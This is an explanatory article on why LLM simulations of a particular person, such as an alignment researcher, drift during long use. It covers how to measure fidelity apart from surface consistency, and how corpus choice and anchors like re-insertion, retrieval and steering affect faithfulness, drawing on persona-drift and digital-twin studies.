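# How to keep an AI simulation of a particular person faithful during long use

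## What a simulated person is and why it drifts

A simulated person is a large language model set up to think and write as one particular real person, called the original. A language model is a program that predicts how a text will continue, and it writes by making such predictions repeatedly. People have used these models to play fictional characters, students and patients. A more demanding use comes from AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems act as people intend. Others want the judgment of a few alignment researchers on far more problems than those researchers have time for. A model that worked as one of them for a day at a time could criticise research plans, follow up half-finished ideas and pass back only what deserved the original's attention.

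As the simulation works, it drifts, meaning that its answers move away from the ones it gave at the start or the ones the original person would give. Drift is obvious in a chatbot playing a pirate but much harder to spot in a simulated researcher, because forty pages of competent argument look much the same whether or not the original would agree with them.

### Proposals for simulating a researcher

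Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* (2023), the best-known proposal with a similar name, concerns human reasoning in general rather than any particular person. The AI safety company argued for systems that reproduce human-like reasoning in parts people can understand, instead of ever larger models that nobody can. It contrasted this plan with uploads, which emulate one person's brain and require people to trust the copying process because the copy itself is a black box. A simulated person built from a language model is also a black box, and the copying process is much cruder. Conjecture has since moved further from copying anyone. A later page, also titled *Cognitive Emulation*, describes models trained for specific, predictable tasks inside systems that engineers assemble from components.

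*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats a language model as a predictor of the world as seen through whatever process collected its training text. A prompt then works as an observation, and the model predicts what would most likely go with it. The paper's hypothetical examples include having the model predict the output of a camera pointed at an alignment researcher's desk, or giving it the start of a researcher's project and asking for the outcome a year later.

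Hubinger and colleagues give an example of how this can go wrong for a named person. Suppose the model learns that Evan Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area. If it knows little about him, it might infer that he went home to his family. If it knows that he grew up in the Bay Area, it might infer an earthquake instead. When the model lacks information about the person, it fills the gap with what is likely for people in general. Hubinger and colleagues add that trusting a long chain of reasoning requires knowing which reasoner the model was predicting at every step. That is harder to know over a long run, which has many steps.

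Others proposed simulating a named individual directly. *Project MIRI as a Service*, a post on the forum LessWrong about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), suggests collecting everything a person ever wrote, training the best available model further on it, and repeating this when a better model comes out. It describes the expected result as "an incomplete but useful digital replica". A commenter suggested testing the replica by putting the same questions to it and to the original researcher, who would then rate the difference.

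The most ambitious version appears in the discussion under *How might we safely pass the buck to AI*, where the post's writer sketched a simulation of Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, doing three months of work. That simulation would build one that does six months of work, and so on up to decades, so that each step requires only a small extension of what came before. The writer argued that faithful simulations would watch for compounding errors, for instance by keeping a varied population whose members fail in different ways and notice each other's faults. Yudkowsky replied that nobody could train an "actress" to simulate him successfully without her becoming dangerous. Another commenter pointed out that much work is serial, so several three-month copies cannot in general replace one six-month run. The writer later said that the scheme was meant to make disagreements concrete, and did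 not expect it to scale efficiently. Every later stage depends on the first simulation staying faithful for three months.

AI researchers that aren't modeled on any particular person are now an alternative to simulations. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) studied whether language models could speed up alignment research. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its automated researchers' best method for fixing ten kinds of alignment failure outperformed ideas from experienced human researchers. Where an experiment can show which method is better, there is now less reason to simulate a particular person. The case for simulating someone remains stronger in conceptual work. *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that people evaluate experimental alignment research fairly well, as they do ordinary science, but judge conceptual research mostly by thinking it over,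 which is a weak check. If no test can identify the good answer, it matters a good deal whose judgment produced it.

### What the model works from

A language model writes text as a series of tokens (words or fragments of words), one at a time. It chooses each token using its weights, which are numbers learned in training, and the text in its context window, which is the limited amount of text it can process at once. The weights stay fixed during a run, so six hours in, whatever makes the simulation resemble this particular person must be in the weights or the context window.

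Builders usually put the description of the person in the system prompt, a block of instructions at the top of the context window. Notes, search results, other people's messages and the model's own replies then accumulate after it. When the window is nearly full, many systems replace the older text with a summary written by a model, a process called compaction.

The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, which its layers transform one after another. These intermediate numbers are called activations, and researchers can read and alter them while the model writes.

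Pre-training on an enormous body of text produces a model that can continue in almost any voice. Developers then use fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, along with other methods to teach the model to play one character by default, a helpful assistant. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) conclude in *The Assistant Axis* that this later training ties the model only loosely to the assistant. A simulated person is a second character added on top of the assistant, usually with far less training or with only a prompt.

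### Why the simulation moves

Much of the discussion of causes starts with attention, the operation by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it writes the next one. Write α<sub>t,i</sub> for the weight that token *i* receives at step *t*. The weights over all earlier tokens sum to one, so the share that goes to a system prompt of length |*s*| is

π(t) = α<sub>t,1</sub> + α<sub>t,2</sub> + … + α<sub>t,|s|</sub>

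and each new page of text competes for the same total. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Persona Drift in Language Model Dialogs*, tracked this share in one attention head of a small model, LLaMA2-7B, over 12 conversations. It stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply from one turn to the next. Their mathematical account, which uses a much simplified model, gives the same picture. Text that the model generates itself stays within a narrow region of the space of possible tokens, and text from outside widens that region.

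Li and colleagues measured drift separately from the fall in attention. They had two copies of the larger LLaMA2-chat-70B talk to each other under different instructions, such as always replying in French, and put a test question to one copy at each of eight rounds. Across 200 random pairings, that copy gradually stopped following its instructions. The researchers only hypothesize that the fall in attention causes the drift. They also found that boosting attention to the prompt gave a better balance of stability and performance than two alternatives. This fits the hypothesis but doesn't prove it, since boosting attention to an instruction should strengthen its effect whatever had weakened it. The models are also old, and the smaller one had a context window of only 4,096 tokens.

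In the same experiment, the copy under test began to take on the persona in its partner's instructions. The fading of its own instructions does not explain this so well. The model seems to follow the tone of the latest text, and Lu and colleagues have better evidence for this. They used each model's activations to place its replies on a scale from the default assistant to characters very unlike it. Across 15,000 user messages, the content of the latest message accounted for 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in the next reply's position, but only 10 per cent of the change from the previous reply. These figures suggest that a reply's position depends mostly on what the user has just written and much less on where the model was before. The result is a correlation, and Lu and colleagues note that each message itself depends on the conversation so far. Their models were also playing only the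 assistant, not a particular person.

There is also good evidence that a persona gives way to the default assistant. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000, through dialogues of more than 100 rounds. Scores for the character's knowledge, its style and staying in role all fell, and they fell further when the user asked for ordinary help, such as a recipe or a travel plan, than when the user interviewed the character. On a personality questionnaire, the models' answers moved away from the character's known profile and towards those the same model gave with no character. The longest dialogues ran to between 60,000 and 110,000 tokens, and every model had a context window of at least 131,000, so the character's description stayed in the window throughout.

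Why a simulated person drifts back toward the assistant is a matter of conjecture. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes an argument by the blogger Nostalgebraist that the assistant is an underspecified fictional character, which patterns from the training data fill in. On this view, a model with no human partner settles into whatever mode its training reinforced most. If so, a simulated researcher who works alone for hours would be at risk of drifting, but the reversion seen in fictional characters does not establish this view.

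A simulated researcher may be especially hard to keep faithful. Lu and colleagues found that a model's activations for roles such as reviewer, analyst and consultant are close to those for the assistant. When they told models to be a researcher or a lawyer, the models typically took the role but still identified as an AI. Bounded tasks, technical questions and editing requests kept models in their assistant character, and a day of research consists largely of those. If this carries over to named people, a simulation of a particular careful researcher would need to change only a little to become a generic careful assistant, and the work itself would push it in that direction.

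### How drift unfolds

The pace of drift varies. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had four models play students with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) who tell a friend about the school day. With no correction, judges' ratings of symptom strength in the conversation fell from 27.5 to 7.6 over 28 turns, on a scale from 0 to 54, and were still falling at the end. The fall was steepest early. The fitted rate for the later part of the conversation accounts for about 12 of the 20 points lost, which leaves about 8 for the first four turns after the initial measurement.

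Drift follows a different pattern in long coding sessions. *CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested how models answered with part of a real coding-agent session in their context, using 57 sessions cut off at ten evenly spaced points. The answers had already shifted at the earliest point, and the shift shrank slightly after that. Compaction did not undo it; across 169 compactions, the average change was 0.03 points on a scale from 0 to 3. In one session examined closely, some models shifted almost at once, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. Shuffled sessions and unrelated ones had a similar effect, which again suggests that the kind of text in the context matters more than its history.

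These results conflict less than they appear to. Ding and colleagues measured the default assistant's manner, such as whether it disclaims having preferences or names a favourite programming language, and their experiment included no simulated person. The size of their effect also depends on the judge, and five families of judge models disagreed even about its direction. Leins and colleagues suggest, but did not test, another reason why some studies find that drift levels off. In task-oriented conversations, the other party's requests may keep reminding the model of its goal, whereas the friend in their scenario never restated who the student was.

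A test after one hour gives a fair idea of the tenth hour if drift sets in early and then holds steady, but it is far too optimistic if the simulation keeps drifting. Neither study had a model play a real, named researcher, so a builder would have to measure how their own simulation drifts over time.

### Five ways to hold it in place

An anchor is anything builders do during a run to hold the simulated person steady or bring it back. Re-insertion puts the core packet, a short, fixed selection of the person's description and writings, back into the context during the run. Retrieval searches the corpus, which is everything the original has written or said that the builders may use, and gives the model the passages that fit the current question. In steering, builders add or hold a direction in the model's activations, called a steering vector, to bring out a trait while the model writes. Checkpoint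 consultation pauses the run at planned points so that the original can answer questions, and the builders use the answers to correct what follows. An ensemble is several independent runs of the same simulation whose results the builders combine.

Fidelity is how well the simulation's judgments match those the original would give on questions whose answers the simulation has not seen. Surface consistency is how well its answers match its own earlier answers, its persona text or the original's style. A simulated researcher could keep the original's vocabulary, favourite examples and impatience with vague definitions for a week and still endorse a plan that the original would have rejected. Most of the drift scores above measure manner, such as a reply in French, visible symptoms, a character's style or a programming assistant's reserve. What Luz de Araujo and colleagues call persona fidelity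 is also largely style and staying in role. An anchor could repair all of those scores and leave the simulation's judgment no closer to the original's, so each of the five needs a test that can distinguish fidelity from surface consistency.

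## Measuring fidelity separately from consistency

Two scores, taken at the same points in a run, can separate fidelity from surface consistency. Both use held-out questions, which the original has answered but whose answers the builders keep from the simulation and use only for testing. A(t) measures fidelity as the share of these questions on which the simulation, at step *t* of the run, gives the original's answer. C(t) measures surface consistency as the share on which it gives the same answer as at step 0.

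C(t) is much easier to measure, because only the simulation has to answer questions, and many published scores resemble it. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a judge model checks each line a character speaks for conflicts with that character's earlier lines. *PICon* (2026) questions eight persona agents and 63 human participants to find contradictions among their own statements, contradictions with real-world facts, and different answers to a repeated question. No agent did well on all three.

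*Point of Order* (2025), which simulates speakers in civic meetings, uses "consistency" to mean the change in two fidelity scores between the first and last tenth of a simulation. That is closer to a fall in A(t) than to C(t).

The two scores constrain each other. A question can stop matching the original, or start matching, only if the simulation changes its answer, so

|A(0) − A(t)| ≤ 1 − C(t)

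A run that repeats every one of its first answers has exactly the fidelity it began with, including its mistakes.

An invented example makes this concrete. A simulated researcher works for 100 steps, each of them one action such as reading a paper or drafting an objection. The original has answered 200 held-out questions about research plans, each with four possible answers. When asked the same questions again some weeks later, the original repeats 80 per cent of the answers. The simulation agrees with the original on 62 per cent of the questions at step 0 and on 50 per cent at step 100. So A(0) is 0.62, A(100) is 0.50, and the questions divide like this:

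| Answer at step 0 | Answer at step 100 | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the original | Matches the original | 90 |
| Matches the original | Does not match | 34 |
| Does not match | Matches the original | 10 |
| Does not match | The same wrong answer | 60 |
| Does not match | Another wrong answer | 6 |

The simulation kept its answer on 150 of the 200 questions, so C(100) is 0.75. If builders now added an anchor that only held it to its current answers, those answers would stay the same from step 100 onwards, but they would still agree with the original only half the time.

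### The original's own consistency

People do not always give the same answer twice, so a simulation should not be expected to match the original 100 per cent of the time. The retest ceiling, R, is how often the original gives the same answer when asked again later. Dividing the simulation's accuracy, A(t), by R gives its normalised accuracy. In the example, this is 0.62/0.80, or 0.775, at the start and 0.50/0.80, or 0.625, at step 100.

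The best-documented real figure comes from survey research, where people call a simulation of one respondent a digital twin. In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) put about 500 questions to 2,058 Americans in three waves, then repeated 88 of them in a fourth a few weeks later. They gave a language model each person's other answers and asked it to predict those 88. People matched their own earlier answers with 81.72 per cent accuracy and the twins reached 71.72 per cent, a ratio of about 88 per cent. Park and colleagues (2024) reported a similar ratio for twins built from interviews.

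The twins' normalised accuracy makes them seem closer to the person than they are, because a rating scale gives partial credit for answers near the right one. Random guessing scored 59.17 per cent, which is a normalised accuracy of 72 per cent, so normalised accuracy means little without the guessing rate. The twins covered (71.72 − 59.17)/(81.72 − 59.17), or 56 per cent, of the distance from the guessing level to the retest ceiling. The same correction, with a guessing rate of 0.25, gives the invented researcher 67 per cent at step 0 and 45 per cent at step 100.

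The ceiling is also only a practical limit. Suppose the original would say yes to some question on four days out of five. Two of the original's answers, given on different days, then agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 0.68, while a simulation that always says yes agrees with the original with probability 0.80. A normalised accuracy slightly above 1 is therefore possible and doesn't imply an error. The wait before asking again also matters, because the original may remember the earlier answer if the gap is too short, and a gap of two years includes real changes of mind.

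### Missing from the start, or lost on the way

At any step, the distance between the simulation and the ceiling has two parts:

R − A(t) = [R − A(0)] + [A(0) − A(t)]

The starting gap, R − A(0), is the shortfall before the run begins. The rest, A(0) − A(t), is drift. In the example, the total shortfall of 0.30 at step 100 is a starting gap of 0.18 plus a drift of 0.12, so most of it was already there at step 0.

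Putting the same text back into the context can be expected to recover only the drift. At best, it recreates the conditions at step 0, when the core packet was fresh, no later text competed for the model's attention, and the simulation scored 0.62. It gives the model no new facts about what the original thinks, so there is no obvious reason why it should also close the starting gap. Every anchor should therefore be judged by how much information about the person it adds beyond what the run had at step 0, which is a good deal for an hour of the original's time and none for a third copy of the core packet.

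One objection is that a model may fail to use information it already has. A fifty-page packet could contain the sentence that settles a question, and the model could overlook it until somebody moved it closer to the question, shortened the packet or told the model to consult it. Better presentation would then raise A, possibly above A(0), without adding any information.

The objection is right in principle, but the evidence so far suggests that the effect is small. Toubia and colleagues tried several ways of prompting GPT-4.1-mini with the same answers. Plain text scored highest, at 71.72 per cent, which was still ten points below the retest figure. A structured data format scored 70.48, and a summary in place of the full answers scored 68.02. Instructing the model to reason first gave 70.39, and having it repeat each question and its options before answering gave 70.45. These were single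 sittings with survey answers, though, and a model might handle a researcher's collected essays much worse.

Builders can test for a presentation effect by also applying the anchor to a copy of the run at step 0. If it raises A there, the original packet was badly presented. Builders should then use the improved version from the beginning and measure drift from its score, which becomes the new A(0).

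Some apparent drift is not a fault. If the simulation reads a convincing paper at step 40, it may abandon an opinion that the original person would also have abandoned. The held-out answers date from before the paper, so the change counts against the simulation. The safest test questions are ones unaffected by anything the simulation read during the run. For the others, only the original person can judge whether the change was reasonable.

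### How large the starting gap is for real people

The largest test of digital twins so far suggests that the gap between a person and their simulation can be very large from the start. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 new pre-registered studies, on subjects such as hiring algorithms, privacy and sharing news, and compared them with their twins on 164 outcomes. Each twin was a model, normally GPT-4.1, with that person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions in its context, about 128,000 characters in all.

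For each outcome, Peng and colleagues measured whether people who gave higher answers also had twins that gave higher answers. The correlation averaged about 0.20, where 1 would mean that the twins ordered people perfectly and 0 that the twins' answers were unrelated to people's answers. Peng and colleagues compare this figure to the correlation between height and intelligence.

Nearly all of the twins' accuracy came from knowing how people in general answer. The twins scored 0.748 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the same model scored 0.734 with no information about the person. With 14 demographic facts, such as age, income and party, it scored 0.746, which is statistically indistinguishable from the full twins' score. Random answers scored 0.629.

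Peng and colleagues describe five distortions:

- **Insufficient individuation.** The twins were too much alike. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and they were closer to the bare model's answers than to those of the people they represented.
- **Stereotyping.** The twins' answers were closest of all to those of twins that knew only the demographic facts.
- **Representation bias.** Twins were more accurate for people with more education and income, and for people with moderate politics and religious habits.
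- **Ideological bias.** Twins expressed more trust in other people and also more favourable views of technology, for instance accepting hiring by algorithm more readily.
- **Hyper-rationality.** Twins showed near-perfect knowledge on factual questions and avoided many of the reasoning errors that their human counterparts made.

Most of these have an equivalent in a simulated researcher. The model may replace the original's odd opinions with those typical of the field, or use a theorem that the original has never understood. The extra knowledge might make it a better research assistant, and Peng and colleagues suggest treating twins as well-informed advisers, but it still makes the simulation less faithful. Representation bias could help or hurt fidelity, because the original is probably well educated but probably also has unusual views, since builders would have little reason to simulate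 someone with average ones.

The results also bear on the objection about presentation. A summary of about 13,000 characters did roughly as well as the full record. Peng and colleagues then trained a conventional statistical model separately for each outcome, using the same personal data and other participants' answers to that question. Even with 650 participants, the correlation between its predictions and people's answers stayed below 0.29. The survey record apparently didn't contain much more information about how a person would answer a new question. A researcher's corpus may contain a lot more about research questions, because it records the person arguing about them, but that would need testing.

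A simulation can reproduce a group's average response without predicting how individuals differ. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, re-examined 12 of the behavioural experiments in the Twin-2K-500 data. In one, the wording of a choice changed people's answers by 0.76 standard deviations and their digital twins' answers by 0.94, which looks like a successful replication. They then subtracted each group's average and tested whether the twins predicted which individuals were above or below it. The correlation in that experiment was 0.003, and the median over the 12 was 0.028. They point out that shuffling the twins among the participants would not change the average effect.

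A correlation across people can't be computed when there is only one original, which leaves agreement across questions. That is the easier test, because a model can do well on it by knowing that almost everybody prefers some answers to others. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) reports separate correlations for how well twins track differences between people on an item and how well a twin reproduces one person's pattern over many items.

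Builders can fill the gap with two comparisons. They can ask the same model the held-out questions without giving it any material about the original. If the bare model also scored 0.50 in the invented example, then by step 100 the simulation would have lost everything the corpus contributed. They can also ask one or two of the original's colleagues to answer the questions. If the simulation agrees with the colleagues as often as with the original, it has captured the school of thought they share rather than the original's own views.

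### What a reader recognises

An alternative to this scoring is to ask people who know the original whether the simulation sounds right. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) does this with the Personal Imitation Game. An interrogator chats by text for up to ten minutes with two players, a friend and an impersonator of that friend, and then has to choose which is the real friend. The interrogator knows from the start which friend both players claim to be.

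The researchers first played it with ten groups of three people who knew each other. Interrogators found the real friend in 17 of 30 rounds (57 per cent), which is consistent with chance. The researchers then built an impersonator of the lead author from a language model, a personality test, a short autobiography, notes on his writing style, and an archive of about 434,000 messages that the system searched during the chat. Twenty of his friends took part. When the system faced a human friend who was also imitating him, interrogators picked the system in 7 of 10 rounds. When it faced the author himself, they picked the author in 13 of 20. Neither result differs reliably from chance, and Wellyanto and colleagues treat both as only suggestive. In a related exercise, the Individual Turing Test, acquaintances rank candidate replies instead.

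The clues that judges used are the more useful finding for simulating a researcher. Wellyanto and colleagues interviewed players after the all-human rounds and sorted the clues they mentioned into 12 types. Most groups relied on word choice, small habits such as typos and emojis, signs of diligence, and signs of sociability. They rarely mentioned values and preferences. Friends who caught the system often did so because it overdid the style, with too many emojis or the same greeting three times. A few noticed differences closer to judgment. One called the other player incompetent and got no reaction, but said the real author "would've pushed back". The system's instructions to stay on topic may partly explain the lack of reaction.

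The discussion topics were tasks like getting a baby elephant off a skyscraper, so considered opinions were unlikely to come up. Having colleagues question a simulated researcher about research would be more informative. Even so, a friend's verdict depends heavily on manner, the trait a language model copies most easily.

In *TwinVoice*, Du, Guo and colleagues (2025) try to score fidelity and consistency separately. Their benchmark draws on Chinese social media posts, Telegram chats and characters in eight novels. A model sees some of a person's past messages and a new situation, then either picks the person's actual reply from four options or writes a reply. The benchmark groups the abilities this requires into mindset coherence (opinions, memory and reasoning) and linguistic expression (vocabulary, tone and syntax), and annotators mark which of the six each item calls for.

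Models did best on vocabulary and opinions, and worst on tone and memory for facts about the person, so the results do not divide neatly into good style and bad judgment. Du and colleagues are not entirely consistent about the weak points, naming memory and syntax in their abstract but memory and the stability of opinions in their conclusion. The gap between recognising and producing a reply is clearer. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the right reply 76 per cent of the time, but when it wrote its own, a judge model matched it to the real one only 48 per cent of the time, where chance is 25 per cent. On a sample of 50 social media items, GPT-5 scored 60 per cent and three human annotators averaged 64 per cent.

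The benchmark separates mindset from expression imperfectly. In items marked as tests of opinion, the model still has to pick out a whole reply, and in the social media set the wrong options are real replies by other users, so a model could recognise the right one by its punctuation. To test a simulated researcher's judgment, builders can rewrite every answer option in the same neutral prose, so that only the content distinguishes them. If they also care about style, they can score it on separate items.

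### Asking without disturbing the run

Testing a simulation in the middle of its work can change the work. If the builders ask 200 questions at step 50, the questions and answers stay in the context window and can influence everything the simulation does afterwards. At the next test, the simulation would also have its earlier answers in context, which would raise C(t) artificially.

Forking avoids this. The builders copy the complete state of the run at step *t*: the context, the notes and files, and any settings that shape how the model writes. They ask the copy a question, record the answer and delete the copy, while the real run continues unaffected. Each question needs its own copy, or one answer will influence the next.

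Ding and colleagues used this procedure, which they call snapshot-then-probe, in the study of coding sessions described earlier. It suits coding sessions because the agent may be halfway through editing a file when a question arrives. Before each question, they told the model in a short message to set the coding task aside. They also asked the same questions after meaningless filler text of the same length (about 30,000 characters) and turn structure, and measured drift as the difference between the two sets of results. The filler shows how much of a change comes from the length of the context alone. For a simulated person, the core packet would go at the top of both versions, and a fall in A after the filler would mean that length alone causes some of the loss.

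Randomness and test timing can both distort the scores. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two copies from the same step will not always agree. C(t) should therefore be compared with the agreement between two copies taken at step 0, which will be somewhat below 1. Asking each question several times also helps. If the run re-inserts the core packet every ten steps, a test just after re-insertion will inflate the scores, so testing just before the next re-insertion is fairer.

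### How many questions

With few questions, a fall in A(t) can easily be luck. For a conventional test, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of noticing a real change, the number of questions is roughly

n ≈ 7.84 × V / Δ²

where Δ is the size of the fall and V measures how much individual questions vary. The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², from the two error rates.

In the invented example, Δ is 0.12. If the builders use different questions at step 0 and step 100, V is 0.62 × 0.38 + 0.50 × 0.50, or 0.486, and they need about 265 questions each time. Using the same questions at both steps requires far fewer, because only those that switch between matching and not matching contribute noise. In the table above, 34 + 10 = 44 of the 200 questions switched, a share of 0.22, so V is 0.22 − 0.12², or 0.206, and about 112 questions are enough. Forking lets the builders reuse the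 questions because they never enter the run itself.

The 200 questions in the example are therefore more than enough to detect the fall, but testing whether an anchor works takes more. An anchor that recovered half the drift would raise A(100) from 0.50 to 0.56. If the same share of questions switched, detecting that improvement would take about 470 questions, and detecting a smaller one would take many more. Finding no difference between two anchors on 200 questions therefore doesn't show that they are equally good.

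Asking more questions measures drift in one run more precisely, but the simulation may read different papers in the next run and drift further, so builders also need several runs.

The main drawback is the time this takes from the original. At two minutes per question, answering 470 questions twice takes about 31 hours, which is a lot for someone who is being simulated because they are short of time. Builders can reduce this by taking questions from decisions the original has already made, such as referee reports and funding recommendations, provided that they remove those documents from the corpus. They can also estimate the retest ceiling from a subset of the questions, though the estimate will be less precise.

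## Choosing the writings to anchor to

The writings that builders give a simulation largely determine how much it differs from the person at the start. They also limit what re-insertion and retrieval can do later.

### Preparing the corpus

Builders start by collecting whatever the original will share, such as papers, posts, talks, referee reports, emails, notes and drafts. They have to remove or label other people's words in emails and shared documents. They also need to date each item by when the original held the views in it, which for a paper may be a year or two before it appeared.

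Co-authored text should be labeled separately, because otherwise the simulation may learn the views the original shares with collaborators. *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?* (Gu, Liu et al., 2026) built simulations of 217 AI researchers from their papers and kept only the papers on which the person was first author, because in that field the first author has typically made the main intellectual contribution. Other fields order names differently, so it is safer to ask the original which parts they wrote or would defend.

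Builders need to remove the held-out material before they make anything else, because a core packet or summary written from the full corpus could carry the answers into the run. They should remove whole documents, and any other passage where the person being simulated says the same thing, since a verdict in a referee report may also appear in an email. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) simulated 1,052 American adults from interviews and tested the simulations on a survey. They screened all 54,694 pairings of survey items and interview questions, first with a model and then by hand, and dropped 27 survey items. Even so, participants stated the answer to about one in ten of the remaining items in their interviews. A researcher with 200 held-out questions and 3,000 passages would have 600,000 pairs to check,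 so a model would have to do most of the screening.

A judgment the person published years ago may have been in the model's pre-training text, and builders cannot remove it from the weights. Private decisions, or ones made after the model's training data ends, are therefore better test material. Builders can still draw some questions from the public record with little effort. *MirrorMind* (2025) describes a benchmark of 200 scientists with 30 to 60 publications each, in which one task is to pick which of ten candidate papers the scientist wrote next. Topic alone could give away many of the answers, so the task tests judgment only loosely.

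Builders also need a way to handle questions on which the original changed their mind. *PersonaTwin* (Chen, Lalor and colleagues, 2025), which simulates patients, treats the latest statement as current and keeps the older one with the tag "possible past data". For a researcher's corpus, builders should keep both opinions, with dates and a sentence on what changed, because the reason for the change often reveals more about the person's judgment than either opinion does. The latest statement is also not always the best one to use. An offhand remark in last month's chat shouldn't displace a position that the original argued for over thirty pages the year before. If the builders can't tell from the writings which view is current, they have to ask the original.

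### How much each kind of material adds

Park and colleagues made the most thorough comparison of inputs. An AI voice interviewer spoke with each participant for about two hours, on subjects from childhood to views on social issues, and the transcripts averaged 6,491 words. Participants then answered the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances, took a personality test, and played economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

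The study became known for a figure of 85 per cent. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that this was normalised accuracy, not raw agreement, and that simulations given only demographic facts reached about 70 per cent on the same scale. Park and colleagues have since rerun the simulations with a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. On 150 GSS questions, the raw accuracies were:

| What the model had | Accuracy (%) |
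|---|---|
| Nothing: the sample's most common answer each time | 59.3 |
| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7 |
| Demographic facts | 60.4 |
| A random fifth of the interview | 67.1 |
| The interview as bullet points | 68.7 |
| The person's other survey answers | 69.3 |
| The whole interview | 69.4 |
| Interview and survey answers together | 72.8 |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5 |

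A short self-description barely helped. The interview and the survey answers each closed half the gap between guessing the most common answer and the retest ceiling, which is how consistently people repeat their own answers. Together they closed two thirds of it. About 1,300 words of interview gave three quarters of the improvement over demographics that the full transcript gave. Reducing the interview to bullet points lost little, so what people said mattered much more than how they said it.

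The economic games went differently. No input predicted a person's choices better than the sample average did, and the simulations with survey answers tracked individuals less closely than those with demographics alone. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews capture people's stated values without capturing how those values turn into choices when something is at stake. The same gap could open between a researcher's essays on which problems matter and the problems they actually spent a year on, which is a reason to include records of decisions. (Three of the study's authors later co-founded a company that develops simulations of people, though the design and data collection came earlier.)

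In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) simulated 500 people from the 2023 wave of the German Socio-Economic Panel, a household survey that has run since 1984 and was not designed for building simulations. They used up to 766 answers per person as input and tested the simulations on 183 held-out questions. They compared 60 combinations of model, amount of input, format and reasoning mode, using only open-weight models, which anyone can download. In one setup, accuracy was 65 to 66 per cent with no information about the person, 70.6 with demographic facts and 76.2 with all the input data. Personal data added nearly 11 points, compared with the 1.4 that Peng and colleagues found with American survey twins. The best of the 60 combinations reached 78.8 per cent.

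This is encouraging but may not carry over to opinions. Most of the held-out questions cover topics such as work, housing, income and migration, where one fact often implies another, and only about 4 per cent cover attitudes, values and personality.

Kinzinger and Hartmann found that, with all the data included, raw questions and answers beat a prose summary for every model, by as much as 9.8 points, though they took up 14,863 tokens against 5,354. One participant had answered "does not apply at all", the lowest of six points, to a question about getting annoyed when others take her attention away. The summary left out the degree and said only that she does not get annoyed. Converting interviews to bullet points did much less damage in Park and colleagues' study, perhaps because interviews contain few graded answers. A researcher's opinions are usually graded, so builders should keep a judgment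 such as "probably wrong, but worth six months" word for word rather than shorten it to "sceptical".

Choosing the input questions on which people differ most worked no better than choosing them at random, which suggests that the amount of input matters more than careful selection. Kinzinger and Hartmann did not test choosing input questions by their relevance to the question being asked.

Chen and colleagues studied written answers instead of multiple choice, using data from more than 8,500 people who each answered four open questions about health, such as why they trust or distrust their doctor. They gave the models a description of each person built from demographic, behavioural and psychological data, with or without the person's answers to the other three questions, and measured how similar the generated text was to the real answer. On one measure, averaged over the four questions, GPT-4o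 scored 0.523 with no information, 0.513 with the description and 0.539 with the description and the three answers. Llama-3-70b scored 0.493, 0.515 and 0.537. The description alone helped only Llama, but adding the person's own answers helped both models a little. The scale is also crude, since GPT-4o reached only 0.573 even with the real answer in the prompt.

### Simulations built from a scholar's writings

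The philosopher Daniel Dennett cooperated with an attempt to build a replica of him. Strasser, Crosby and Schwitzgebel (2022), in *How far can we get in creating a digital replica*, describe working from his complete works. Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023), in *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, then fine-tuned GPT-3 on Dennett's writings. They asked both him and the model ten philosophical questions, and collected four answers to each from the model without picking the best. They then asked 425 participants to identify Dennett's answer among the five.

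*Artificial intelligence and the limits of the humanities* (2023) reports that 25 experts on Dennett's work picked out his real answer from among four written by a model 51 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance. Readers of philosophy blogs did about as well, and ordinary participants were near chance. Schwitzgebel and colleagues had expected the experts to do much better. Still, just one convincing answer from the model was enough to mislead them, and the task tested whether they could recognise Dennett's text, not whether the model was faithful to him.

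Gu and colleagues came closer to testing that. They grouped each researcher's papers by topic and held back the most recent topic, typically about two years newer than the rest. They gave models the reasoning from the introductions of the earlier papers and asked them to produce the reasoning for a paper on the new topic. A judge model then scored how similar the result was to the real introduction, from 1 to 5. GPT-5.1 scored 3.64 with no papers, 3.49 with another researcher's papers and 3.62 with the researcher's own earlier papers. The three other models in the main comparison also did slightly worse with the researcher's earlier papers than with none. All four improved when given the researcher's papers on the same new topic, so having papers on the topic seems to matter more than general knowledge of the author.

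Three senior PhD students also rated 100 outputs from each of two models given the earlier papers. They judged that the author's way of thinking had carried over in none of one model's outputs and 2 per cent of the other's. More than half of the outputs simply imitated past work by reusing its methods on the new problem. The raters agreed only moderately, but the true rates are still unlikely to be high.

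Training did not help much either. When Gu and colleagues trained a single model on all the researchers, its word overlap with the real introductions rose from 22 to 27, while its score for sharing the author's starting assumptions fell from 3.51 to 2.71. Training separately on each researcher left both figures about the same.

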